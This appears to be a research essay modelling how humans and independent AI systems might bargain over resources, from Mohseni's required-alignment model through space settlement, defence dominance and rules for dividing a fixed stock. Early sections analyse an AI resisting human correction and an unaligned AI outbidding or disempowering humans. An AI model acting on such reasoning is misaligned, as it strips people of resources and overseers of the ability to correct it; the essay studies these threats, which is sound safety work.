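The individual numbers depend on the units for output and welfare, so 0.94 isn't a usable target for testing an AI. The important result is the upward trend, which depends on what Mohseni calls the *premise of insatiable goals*. Under this premise, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to humans who are just back at their old welfare. An AI that wants as many computers as possible fits the premise, but if an AI wants to prove a particular theorem and then stop, the premise fails and the alignment it needs levels off below 1.

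Mohseni tested the premise by running the model with 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Where independence, bargaining power and human losses from conflict were all high, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's output grew with capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. The required alignment therefore depends heavily on what goals AI systems turn out to have, which the model can't determine.

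By Theorem 4, the human share never rises as the AI's bargaining position improves, which implies that the required alignment never falls. The theorem doesn't need the premise.

### Cheap humans, and AI that leaves them alone

Mohseni agrees that a rich enough civilization could keep humans comfortable on a tiny fraction of its resources, but an AI that doesn't care about them at all still loses a little output on everything it leaves them. Growth helps if the AI cares somewhat. If resources become more productive for humans as fast as they do for the AI, required alignment can stay at 0.73 instead of approaching 1. Mohseni doubts this will happen, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

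People may also want a say in what the AI does. If they value being able to correct it, even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist, and some alignment is needed to outweigh that reason. Suppose humans give control and consumption equal weight, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. The required alignment is then at least 0.5 if full control gives humans an even chance of correcting the AI, and at least 0.67 if full control makes correction certain. This requirement rises as oversight improves, but not with capability.

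Others argue that an AI with no need for humans could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had before AI. But the AI could harm humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. An AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too. The argument that an AI could leave humans alone is more convincing if the AI has limited goals or can get everything it wants somewhere humans don't live.

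### If capability stops rising

Mohseni doesn't consider a ceiling on capability, so applying his model to technological maturity goes beyond what he proves. The immediate effect is reassuring, because even for an AI with insatiable goals, required alignment stops rising when capability does, at a level below 1. That level depends on the final ratio between what the AI can do with a unit of resources and what humans can do with it.

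However, the bargain can also freeze at a level that is bad for humans. Suppose a fully independent AI has alignment of 0.95 and all the bargaining power, *s* is 10, and a conflict would cost humans 80% of their pre-AI welfare. If capability stops at 10, the AI chooses to leave humans 29% of resources, and their welfare is about 150% of what it was before AI. If capability stops at 100, they get 6.4% of resources and 75% of their old welfare. If it stops at 1,000, the AI would prefer to leave them nothing, and they get only the 20% of their old welfare that they would have after a conflict.

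The middle outcome is very stable. Humans at 75% would fall to 20% if they fought, and the AI already has the division it likes best. With power fixed, neither side can expect better terms later, so neither has a reason to reopen the agreement, and nothing else in the model would change it. An arrangement can therefore last indefinitely and still leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Whether they end up at 150% or 75% depends on how aligned the AI is and where capability happens to stop, and maturity doesn't improve either.

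The AI's independence from humans could also keep rising after its capability stops growing, as it builds more robots. If independence rose from 85% to 95%, humans facing an AI that doesn't care about them at all would lose all chance of keeping their old level of welfare through trade.

Adding hardware after capability stops advancing could widen the gap in computing for a very long time without pushing humans below where they started. Suppose humans need a tenth of all resources to maintain their welfare, and the total stock then grows tenfold. They now need only a hundredth, and the AI gives up exactly as much output to provide it as before, so the required alignment doesn't change. Human threats also keep their value as long as humans can still destroy the same number of factories, because the fraction they can destroy shrinks in proportion to the fraction they need. These results would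 no longer hold if expansion put the AI's factories beyond human reach or gave either side new ways to attack.

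## Whether settling space keeps changing the balance of power

A technologically mature civilization would still have almost all of the universe left to settle. Each star system a party takes gives it more matter and energy it could use in a conflict, so relative power could keep shifting as long as one side expands faster than the other. How far it shifts depends mainly on whether the parties want the same systems and whether a settler can hold a system after arriving.

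### How settlement would work

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to settle every galaxy that probes can still reach. They assumed engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task that people can do.

The project starts on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit round the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Even if it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years.

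Electromagnetic guns then fire probes straight at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can already build an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. The gun accelerates the probe, but the probe needs its own rocket to slow down, so nearly all of its mass is fuel. On arrival, the replicator builds collectors and guns of its own and fires probes at the stars around it. Two or three generations of probes would reach almost every star.

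| Rocket used for braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of one probe with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy | The same with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

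The times are based on the assumptions that the collectors surround the Sun and turn a third of its light into useful power, and that the launch wastes half of that power. Six hours of sunlight is about 0.07% of a year's. A faction with a thousandth of the Sun's output could collect enough energy for the fusion version in 250 days, so it wouldn't have to be dominant to start settling the universe.

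Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust their weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, and they calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies. Because the losses grow exponentially, that number would rise to about 700 trillion if space contained ten times as much dangerous dust.

### How quickly a head start fades

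Settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed *v* fill a volume of (4/3)π(*vt*)³ after *t* years. That volume grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million.

Suppose two parties expand at nearly the speed of light, each into its own half of the sky, and one starts ten years before the other. At year 20, the leader has travelled 20 light-years and the follower 10, so the leader holds 2³ = 8 times the follower's volume. At year 1,000, it holds (1,000/990)³, or about 1.03 times, the follower's volume. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a density of 0.004 star systems per cubic light-year. At that density, the leader's margin grows from about 59 systems at year 20 to about 249,000 at year 1,000, when each side has more than eight million.

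The ratio between them falls by about 13% in the year after year 20, and by 0.003% in the year after year 1,000. The yearly change shrinks with the square of the time elapsed, so the changes add up to a finite total and this source of drift fades.

Settling space keeps changing the balance of power if only one side expands. Suppose humans keep the Solar System and AI systems take everything else. The AI side then holds roughly 17,000 systems when its frontier is 100 light-years out and 17 million at 1,000 light-years. Every tenfold increase in time multiplies its holdings by a thousand, however small the yearly growth rate has become. In practice growth would be less regular because the Milky Way is a thin disc. Once the settlers filled its thickness, their holdings would grow with the square of time instead of the cube. Growth would nearly stop when they reached the galaxy's edge, until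 probes arrived at other galaxies.

Faster settlers also have a lasting advantage, since those moving at 99% of light speed always hold about 1.9 times the volume of those moving at 80%. At technological maturity both sides would know the same designs, but the side with more resources might be able to build faster probes, at least until dust or radiation stopped either side from going faster.

### Racing for the same systems

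If both parties instead start from the Solar System and want the same stars, and the first to arrive keeps each one, a follower travelling at the leader's speed reaches every star ten years late and gets none of them. The same head start that was worth 3% at year 1,000 now gives the leader every star.

Extra speed can beat a head start over a long enough distance. A probe that leaves *d* years late at speed *v*₂ still arrives first if

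*L*/*v*₁ > *d* + *L*/*v*₂,

where *L* is the distance and *v*₁ is the leader's speed. If the leader travels at 80% of light speed and the follower leaves ten years later at 99%, the follower overtakes at about 42 light-years. The leader keeps some 1,200 nearby systems and loses the rest of the galaxy.

If both groups launch at the same moment and can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them slightly faster. Rivals who expect better technology may therefore wait for maturity before launching. Since the richer side would then win outright, the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. The largest division of resources in history might begin just as invention ended, which weakens the hope that maturity will bring calm.

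The richer side can still lose by choosing its targets badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads directly for a destination 200 light-years away and gets there in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years by the direct route. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their energy for a faster launch, it arrives in 214. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build industry in the new systems, which Sandberg elsewhere estimates at about 40 years. That delay would eliminate the 26-year lead in this example, though not necessarily over longer distances.

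### Holding a system against attack

The rule that the first to arrive keeps a star system works only if later arrivals can't take it by force. MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their owners could in principle keep the first allocation indefinitely. "Finders keepers" would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled procedure could also entrench a mistake. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

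Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, tested the idea of defence dominance by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, after both had finished inventing. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers give no warning, and a galaxy's combined beams could vaporize a planet in less than a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over that time, while a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere.
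- Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target. However, one that travels at 90% of light speed gives the defender more than 250,000 years of warning if it sees the launch. The defender doesn't have to destroy the projectile, only blind it and push it slightly off course.
- Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They then have to fight an enemy that has all its industry on the spot.

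Millidge concludes that an attacker would lose more than it gained unless the defender was young or careless, though an attacker that hated the defender enough might accept the loss. Wiblin, who presented this analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026, expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settled it first.

Much of this advantage comes from the distance between galaxies. Between stars five light-years apart, a laser's aim is ten years out of date instead of five million. Defenders would get at most seven months' warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed, and 18 days' warning of one at 99%. The essayist Gwern argues that attackers have the advantage at this scale, because a solar system's defenders would not see fast ships until it was too late. A border between humans and AI systems would probably run between nearby stars, or through the Solar System, long before it ran between galaxies.

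Defenders also have to give up some efficiency. Collectors around a star are efficient but easy to hit, so in Millidge's account a careful defender spreads out into billions of moving habitats instead. People on Earth can't do that because, as Wiblin points out, astronomers can predict the planet's orbit billions of years ahead. An arrangement that gives humans the Earth and AI systems the rest of space would leave humans with the hardest position to defend.

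Sandberg offers an argument that defenders have an advantage that doesn't depend on distance. A defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy a system's resources rather than surrender them, and an invader that wanted those resources would then use more than it gained. The threat is believable from a party with many systems, but much less so from one that would be destroying its only home.

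Even strong defence dominance may not protect a small party. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 times as much as the defender. If the defender spends 1% of a star system's resources on defence, capturing the system would take as many resources as it contains, which deters anyone attacking for profit. But if the AI side held a million systems and humans held one, the AI side could overwhelm the human defences with a millionth of its resources, and might do so to remove a threat. When only one side expands, the other becomes less safe over time even if weapons don't improve.

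The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in a 2025 talk that he is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident defenders would win in space, though he doesn't claim expertise in the physics. A commenter on the talk put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%, but worried that a small group might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Carlsmith's doubt seems fair, because nobody has tested any of these weapons, and Millidge, who admits to not being a physicist, analysed distances that give defenders an unusually large advantage.

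### What a race would waste

Racing can use up resources without changing who gets what. If two equal rivals both travel at 80% of light speed, they divide the stars the same way they would at 99%. But according to Armstrong and Sandberg, a fusion probe that can brake from 99% has to weigh about a billion tonnes at launch, compared with about 14 tonnes at 80%. On their assumptions, launching one of the faster probes would take three hours of the Sun's output, half the energy needed to send the slower kind to every galaxy in reach. Over 1,000 light-years, the faster probe would arrive 240 years sooner.

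Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, explains why settlers might race anyway. His model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, that whoever lands first keeps the system, and that settlers vary in how they behave. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and 100 of them start new colonies. Some colonies can then give up part of that growth to make their seeds faster. Their descendants reach the next systems first, and slower settlers fall behind the frontier. Selection for speed continues until colonies have traded all their surplus growth for speed and, on average, only one seed from each colony succeeds. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

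Hanson's model depends on selection over many generations of short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that if probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there may be only two steps between the first culture and its furthest descendants, which leaves little time for such selection. Sandberg adds that even very fast expansion would use only a small part of the resources it reached. These replies make Hanson's outcome less likely, but two rivals could still waste a lot of resources in a single round of launches.

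An agreement would remove the motive for racing only if it assigned the star systems before anyone launched. A party that gained nothing by arriving early could travel at whatever speed used the fewest resources. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such deals because every racer would rather go slower, except one that values expansion for its own sake. Enforcement is harder because settlers at the frontier would be moving at a large fraction of light speed, a problem Hanson raises for property rights there. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a dominant group sends ahead to stop others from settling. Two parties could instead send probes that both had inspected, with instructions to turn away anyone who landed on the wrong side of the border.

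Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The best time to reach an agreement is probably before the first launch, while all parties are still close enough to negotiate and to stop anyone who cheats.

### Settlements too far apart to govern

Any central authority loses control with distance. If a settlement ten light-years away breaks a treaty, its neighbours find out ten years later, and their response takes at least another ten to arrive. Industry that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in those 20 years. At 1,000 light-years, sending a message and getting a reply takes 2,000 years.

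Slow communication across space also brings back disputes about relative strength, because each side has to guess what the other has built since the last news arrived. At technological maturity, neither side can surprise the other with a new invention, but either could still build a fleet before the other finds out.

Sandberg warns that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once settlements are too far apart to coordinate. An 80,000 Hours interview page suggests that humanity may want to set some rules for all its descendants while everyone is still on or near one planet. Armstrong and Sandberg are more optimistic about central control because their scheme involves so few generations. But a settlement founded directly from Earth could still change a great deal over a million years of self-government.

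Phil Torres used evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue in Nautilus that settling the universe could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of space as a lawless struggle "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Independent settlements are much less alarming if each can defend itself, so the disagreement depends partly on whether defenders would have the advantage over attackers.

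The expansion of the universe will carry clusters of galaxies out of one another's reach in roughly 100 billion years. After that, nobody in one cluster can attack or help anybody in another. A faction could escape its rivals much sooner by heading for galaxies that those rivals could no longer reach by the time they set out.

### Meeting somebody else

Contact with aliens could upset an arrangement between humans and AI systems even if both had kept to it perfectly. If defence is easier than attack, the aliens would mostly limit further expansion. If it isn't, humans and AI systems might have to rearm, and a treaty that had restricted weapons or growth would leave them weaker than neighbours without one. When an audience member raised this problem with Carlsmith, he agreed that a civilization with such a treaty would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race.

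Carlsmith doubts that we will meet aliens, because he thinks the simplest explanation for the empty sky is that life is extremely rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, so the absence of visitors so far is some evidence for Carlsmith's view. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region if life on Earth died out at around 50%.

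If we assume Earth has gone a billion years without alien visitors, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 0.1% chance of an arrival in the next million years and 50% in the next billion. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people might never have evolved on a planet that aliens had already settled. Still, alien contact is a minor risk for an arrangement meant to last 10,000 years, but could be a serious one for an arrangement meant to last as long as the stars.

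### Evidence for judging an arrangement

Engineers could gather much of the useful evidence within the Solar System. They could fire projectiles at dummy targets and compare the energy needed to launch them with the energy needed to deflect them. If deflection still takes little energy with a few days' warning, defence between nearby stars looks promising. They could also measure how much output a group of habitats loses by moving unpredictably. A 5% loss would be reasonable in exchange for safety, but if the loss were 90%, most owners would probably stay in fixed orbits and remain easy targets.

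Test flights would show how much dust there is and how fast probes can safely go. If every party can reach the top speed, extra resources can't give anyone a lead, and the order of launch decides who gets contested systems. If only the parties with the most resources can reach it, resources matter more than a head start. Astronomers can look for other civilizations by the starlight they block. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

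The terms of the arrangement matter as much as the physics. A treaty that gives each side its own region and lets both expand keeps later shifts in power small. A treaty that confines humans to the Solar System lets the gap in power grow for as long as there are new systems to take. One that doesn't cover empty systems encourages a race to claim them.

A judge also needs to know whether anyone has already launched in secret. Sending one fusion probe at 80% of light speed takes 9 × 10^20 joules, which is more than humanity now uses in a year and would be very hard to hide. But a civilization that used all the Sun's light would collect that much energy in about two millionths of a second.

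## Dividing a fixed stock of resources

Once settlers own every star system they can reach, a party can get more matter and energy only from another party. Shares always add up to 100%, but when the total grows, a party whose share falls can still end up with more than before. If the total grows by 3% in a year, a party whose share falls from 50% to 49% ends up about 1% richer. If the total stays the same, the same fall in share leaves it 2% poorer. The worry is that arguments over shares would become much more bitter without growth.

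### How much there is to divide

People on Earth could ever divide at most the affectable universe, which *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) defines as everything that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Its total energy, including mass, is about 10^70 joules. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider would reach only 4.1 billion galaxies, partly because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

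Most of this stock may be impossible to use. About 69% of the energy is dark energy, the unknown form that makes the expansion of space accelerate. Of the matter, 98% is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies. Dropping the remaining 2% into black holes would turn about 5.7% of its mass into light. That would yield only about 0.035% of the total energy, which is still far more than the stars will ever give off by shining.

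The stock also shrinks, because the space between groups of galaxies is stretching ever faster, so a signal sent today can reach some galaxies that a later signal can't. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the galaxies, a billion years 20%, and ten billion years 80%. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be within reach. Halving a ship's speed loses more than waiting ten billion years, because it cuts the volume the ship can reach to an eighth.

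The expansion of the universe can reduce one side's resources more than the other's. Suppose a treaty gives one side the nearer half of the reachable galaxies and the other side the farther half, and nobody sets out for a billion years. The galaxies that become unreachable in that time are all in the farther half. The side that owns that half loses 40% of its allotment, and the other side's share of what remains rises from 50% to 62.5%.

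All these figures assume that dark energy keeps a constant density, and astronomers disagree about whether it does. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), based on a large map of galaxies, reports a deviation from constant density of about three standard deviations. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) assumes that the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density never changes, and reports a value for that ratio consistent with constant density, with an uncertainty of 2%. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model in which dark energy has recently weakened, and got a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. That probability depends heavily on the model, and in the model's best-fitting version the universe doesn't collapse.

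If the universe kept expanding but the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies a civilization could reach, although it would eventually run into other civilizations. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any such neighbour we could plausibly detect would leave us less room. On the standard view, dark energy is constant, and Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilization can then last only a finite time. A treaty that divides the stock by percentages would work better when estimates are revised than one that promises a number of galaxies.

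### Growth and zero-sum thinking

The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico in the 1960s, thought that many societies see all good things as limited, so that one family's gain has to be another's loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this outlook depends on economic experience. They asked about 20,400 US residents whether some people gain at others' expense in four settings: trade between countries, citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and income classes. They combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1, which averaged a little over 0.5. The index was about 0.022 lower for each step that a respondent's household had risen above their parents' on a five-point income scale.

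Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, an international poll, to study growth itself. Among 91,029 people, those whose country had grown faster during their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms, after adjustment for age, sex, birth year, country and survey wave. The slope was −0.372 with a standard error of 0.099, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the relationship is weak. No growth during those 20 years, rather than 2% a year, predicts a zero-sum score only about 0.007 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

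In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people judge how they are doing partly against their own past and partly against other people. When most of them are better off than they used to be, they care less about their rank and become more tolerant of minorities and more generous to the poor. When incomes stagnate, they can feel better off only by comparison with other people. Friedman found this pattern in American, British, French and German history, though he had to treat the United States in the Depression of the 1930s as an exception. A few national histories aren't enough to separate the effect of growth from other causes.

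For human societies, this evidence suggests friction more than collapse. The more zero-sum Americans in the survey wanted more redistribution and tighter immigration rules, which people usually settle at elections. The family income result is mildly reassuring, because some families can rise in the ranking while total output stays flat, and falling had no clear opposite effect. If the relationship is causal, people in a stationary society might think in less zero-sum terms if families often changed places than if the ranking stayed fixed.

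These surveys are much weaker evidence about very rich parties, since no respondent was remotely as rich as the owner of a galaxy. They provide almost no evidence about AI. An AI system has no childhood in which its country's economy could shape it, and its attitude to other parties' gains would come from its training and goals. Since the stock would in fact be fixed, an AI system could also reach that conclusion without any bias.

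### Mill's stationary state

Most economists of the early nineteenth century dreaded the end of growth. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), argued that it would probably leave mankind better off. He disliked a society in which people struggle to get ahead of one another, and he thought that the richest countries needed a better distribution of wealth more than higher output. Even without growth, culture, morals and machinery could keep improving, and better machinery would shorten the working day instead of adding to wealth.

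Mill's stationary state differs from technological maturity because invention continues in it. Mill also required that population stop growing, because otherwise ever more people would have to live off the same land. AI systems that copied themselves could break this condition far faster than human births could.

A modern argument for calm starts from diminishing returns. A second planet does much less good for someone who already has one than a second meal does for a hungry person. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very rich people would soon satisfy most of their self-interested wants, leaving nearly all their resources for aims that don't satiate, which might include helping others.

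Human claims would also be tiny compared with the stock. If humans kept the whole Milky Way and AI systems took everything else, the AI systems would give up one galaxy in 20 billion. By Ord's figures, they would lose about as much by delaying their expansion three or four months.

An AI with insatiable goals would still rather have the extra galaxy, however small the concession. People may be hard to satisfy too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galactic art installations than a rival has. So far, great wealth doesn't seem to make people give most of it away. Today's billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a real return of 5%.

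### When both sides can still gain from trade

Trade can make both parties better off without creating any matter or energy, if they value resources differently. Suppose there are 100 nearby star systems and 100 distant ones, and each side owns half of each kind. Humans value a nearby system ten times as much as a distant one, while the AI side values them all equally. If humans swap their 50 distant systems for 25 nearby ones, their holdings rise in value from 550 to 750 by their own measure, and the AI side's rise from 100 to 125 by its measure. If the AI side also valued nearby systems at ten to one, no swap could help both.

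When values are proportional to quantity, as in this example, swaps help both parties only if their exchange rates differ. With diminishing returns, two parties with identical tastes can also gain from swapping if one has plenty of metal and little energy while the other has the reverse. Forethought expects several differences to remain at maturity. Parties may prefer different places or kinds of resource, and some will be more patient than others. They may also feel differently about risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens already hold a distant galaxy.

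Two parties may also find a single use of resources that suits them both. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would please both people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. Suppose each party gets a fraction *h* as much from a shared unit of resources as it would from having that unit to itself. Together they get 2*h* from the unit instead of 1, so sharing can beat dividing if *h* is more than one half.

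This could help a small party a great deal. If *h* is 0.9, the owner of 99% of the stock could put a tenth of all resources to shared use and keep the other nine-tenths. It would get 0.9 × 10% + 90% = 99%, the same as before. The owner of the other 1% would get the equivalent of 9%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such gains would be common between parties whose desire for more resources never lessens. Each would want matter arranged in one very specific way, so a compromise would probably be worth little to either. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. For example, two groups that care most about worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

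### Opposed goals and threats

Two parties have nothing to trade if one wants exactly what the other wants to prevent and neither cares about anything else. The same is true of rivalry over rank, because a party can move up only if another moves down. Rivalry over rank also removes a reason for peace. If a war would destroy 20% of everything but leave each side's share unchanged, parties that cared only about their shares would lose nothing by fighting it, so Powell's bargaining surplus would be zero.

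Threats can undo the benefits of trade even between parties with compatible goals. Suppose one party cares about animals and the other doesn't. The second could threaten to keep billions of animals in misery unless the first gave it resources, which it would otherwise have no reason to do. The first party may do better by giving in than by refusing, but it would have been better off if the other had never existed. A trade made without threats can't have that result, because either party can decline it and keep what it has.

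The damage from threats depends on how much harm a given amount of resources can do. Suppose parties spend only 2% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does fifty times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The harm then outweighs all the good done by the other 98%. Even threats that nobody carries out can transfer resources, and people unwilling to make threats could lose most of what they own to people who will. Forethought suggests that superintelligent systems could draw up unbreakable contracts, which would protect ordinary trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't looked deeply into threats, and they aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

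Both parties can therefore gain from a fixed stock if either their exchange rates differ or they can share a use with *h* above one half, and if neither can profit by first making the other's position worse.

### How saving shifts shares

Owners' shares of a fixed stock of resources can change without conquest, trade or invention. Suppose two owners start with equal holdings, and each century one uses 1% of what it has left while the other uses 2%. After 10,000 years, the first still has 0.99^100, or 36.6%, of its original holding, and the second has 0.98^100, or 13.3%. The first owner then holds about 73% of what is left, and after 20,000 years it holds 88%.

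The speed of this drift depends on the gap between the two spending rates. If the owners spent 1% and 2% per billion years instead of per century, the thriftier one would take 100 billion years to reach 73% of the remaining stock.

Both owners consume the same total in the end, since each eventually uses up its own half. But while the resources last, the thriftier owner has more to fight or bid with. If its chance of winning a war rose in line with its holdings, from 50% to 73%, and war would destroy 20% of what was at stake, it would accept no less than 59% of anything in dispute, up from 40%. A treaty that gave the two owners equal shares of a common project would then need new terms, even though neither had broken it.

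Economists have found a stronger version of this effect in economies where savings earn a return. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if people differ in patience, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. Robert Becker proved this in 1980 for a model in which households can't borrow against future wages. The impatient households in Becker's model can still live on their wages, but impatient humans couldn't do so if machines had made human labour nearly worthless.

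MacAskill and Moorhouse think the advantage of patience might favour altruists, who have more reason to save for people not yet born. But a patient party could just as easily be selfish or misguided. They add that trade could bring about the shift much faster than saving, since an impatient owner could sell its claim on the far future for more resources now. Its successors might regret the sale and have nothing left to bargain with.

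Waiting may also allow more computing from the same energy, because computing can take less energy in the cold and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that a joule saved for 500 billion years might power a trillion times as much computing as a joule used now. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may never work in such cold, and he notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned the strategy.

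A treaty could cancel the drift by equalizing holdings every few centuries, but each owner would then keep only half of whatever it saved, which would give both a reason to spend faster.

### Rules for dividing the stock

The table compares six rules in a case where 8 billion humans and 8 billion AI systems begin with equal claims and equal wealth, and the AI population then doubles ten times.

| Rule | Human share after ten AI doublings | Main weakness |
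|---|---|---|
| Fixed share for each side | 50% | Takes no account of later needs |
| Equal share for each living person | 0.1% | Rewards copying |
| Auction for existing wealth | 50% if wealth stays equal | The richest side buys the most |
| Auction with equal credits for each living person | 0.1% of the credits | Rewards copying |
| Equal shares with a cap on copying | 50% if the cap holds | Someone has to define and count persons |
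| Equal shares for everyone alive on a set date, split among their copies and children | 50% | Later minds may start with almost nothing |

To divide resources into fixed shares, the parties have to agree on what they are dividing. Half of the galaxies may not contain half of the usable energy, and the nearest galaxies are worth more to a party that wants resources sooner. Even after a fixed first division, the shares can still change if the parties save at different rates.

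An auction handles differences in taste well because each party can bid for what it values most. But if AI systems already owned most industry, they could outbid humans for nearly everything. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described an auction in 1981 that avoids this problem, in which people shipwrecked on an island each get the same number of clamshells and bid for the island's resources until nobody prefers anyone else's purchases to their own. Someone still has to decide who counts as a person and therefore gets clamshells.

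If every living person gets an equal share, a side that can copy its members at will can keep increasing its total. It gains by doing so until a share is only enough to run one copy. The Sun could power about 10^28 emulated people at the physical limit. If each had an equal claim on its output, each would get about 0.04 watts, and a human body needs about 100. Human population growth would also undermine the equal-share rule, but more slowly. At 0.1% a year, a population grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 years.

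Voting raises the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about them. A side that can copy its members can make itself the majority before any vote.

A cap on copying needs a definition of a single person. A side limited to a million minds could run each of them a thousand times faster, merge a thousand into one very large mind, or keep spare copies in storage during inspections. Inspectors might find it easier to measure computing hardware than to count minds, but a cap on hardware is a fixed share of resources.

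Freezing claims on a set date removes the reward for copying, because a mind that later makes 999 copies of itself has to split its share among a thousand minds. The parties have to announce the date after it has passed, or each side will rush to multiply before it arrives. Minds created later would depend on gifts, and they might not feel bound by a bargain that left them with nothing.

The outcome also depends on when the parties bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that some people mainly want goods they can quickly get enough of, so a bargain made today could give them most of what they want while taking little from anyone else. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods and would value each further unit of resources as much as the last, so a modest offer would no longer satisfy them.

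A settlement could combine several of these rules. Each side would get a fixed share, divide it among its own members however it liked, and trade with the other side. If one side then copied its members, only that side would have less per member. The human side would still need its own rule once some people could make emulated copies of themselves and others couldn't or wouldn't.

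## Whether the parties' values stay the same

Every rule for dividing resources relies on each side continuing to want roughly what it wanted when it agreed. In the earlier trade, humans valued a nearby star system ten times as much as a distant one and gave up their 50 distant systems for 25 nearby ones, which left them with 75 systems and the AI side with 125. The deal was worth 750 distant systems to them, while a war with even odds that destroyed 20% of everything would have been worth only 440 on average. If people came to value all systems equally some centuries later, the same war would give them the equivalent of 80 systems on average, so they would rather fight than keep their 75. The AI side would probably hand over a few systems to avoid a war, but that would end the old arrangement even though neither side had gained any power.

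*Value drift* is change over time in what a person, an AI system or an institution aims at. It has several sources, most of which can affect both the human and the AI side.

| Source | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generational replacement | Children don't fully share their parents' views | New models replace old ones |
| Learning | New facts and experiences | Updates made while doing a job |
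| Cultural change | Pressure to think as others do | Possible if systems learn from people or each other |
| Moral argument | Persuasion, reflection | The same, perhaps much faster |
| Deliberate self-modification | Clumsy today, perhaps precise later | Direct changes to code or weights |
| Copying errors | Imperfect teaching and records | Flipped bits |

Technological maturity would end only the drift that new inventions cause. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. People in a mature civilization could still die, argue and follow fashions, and their values could change as a result.

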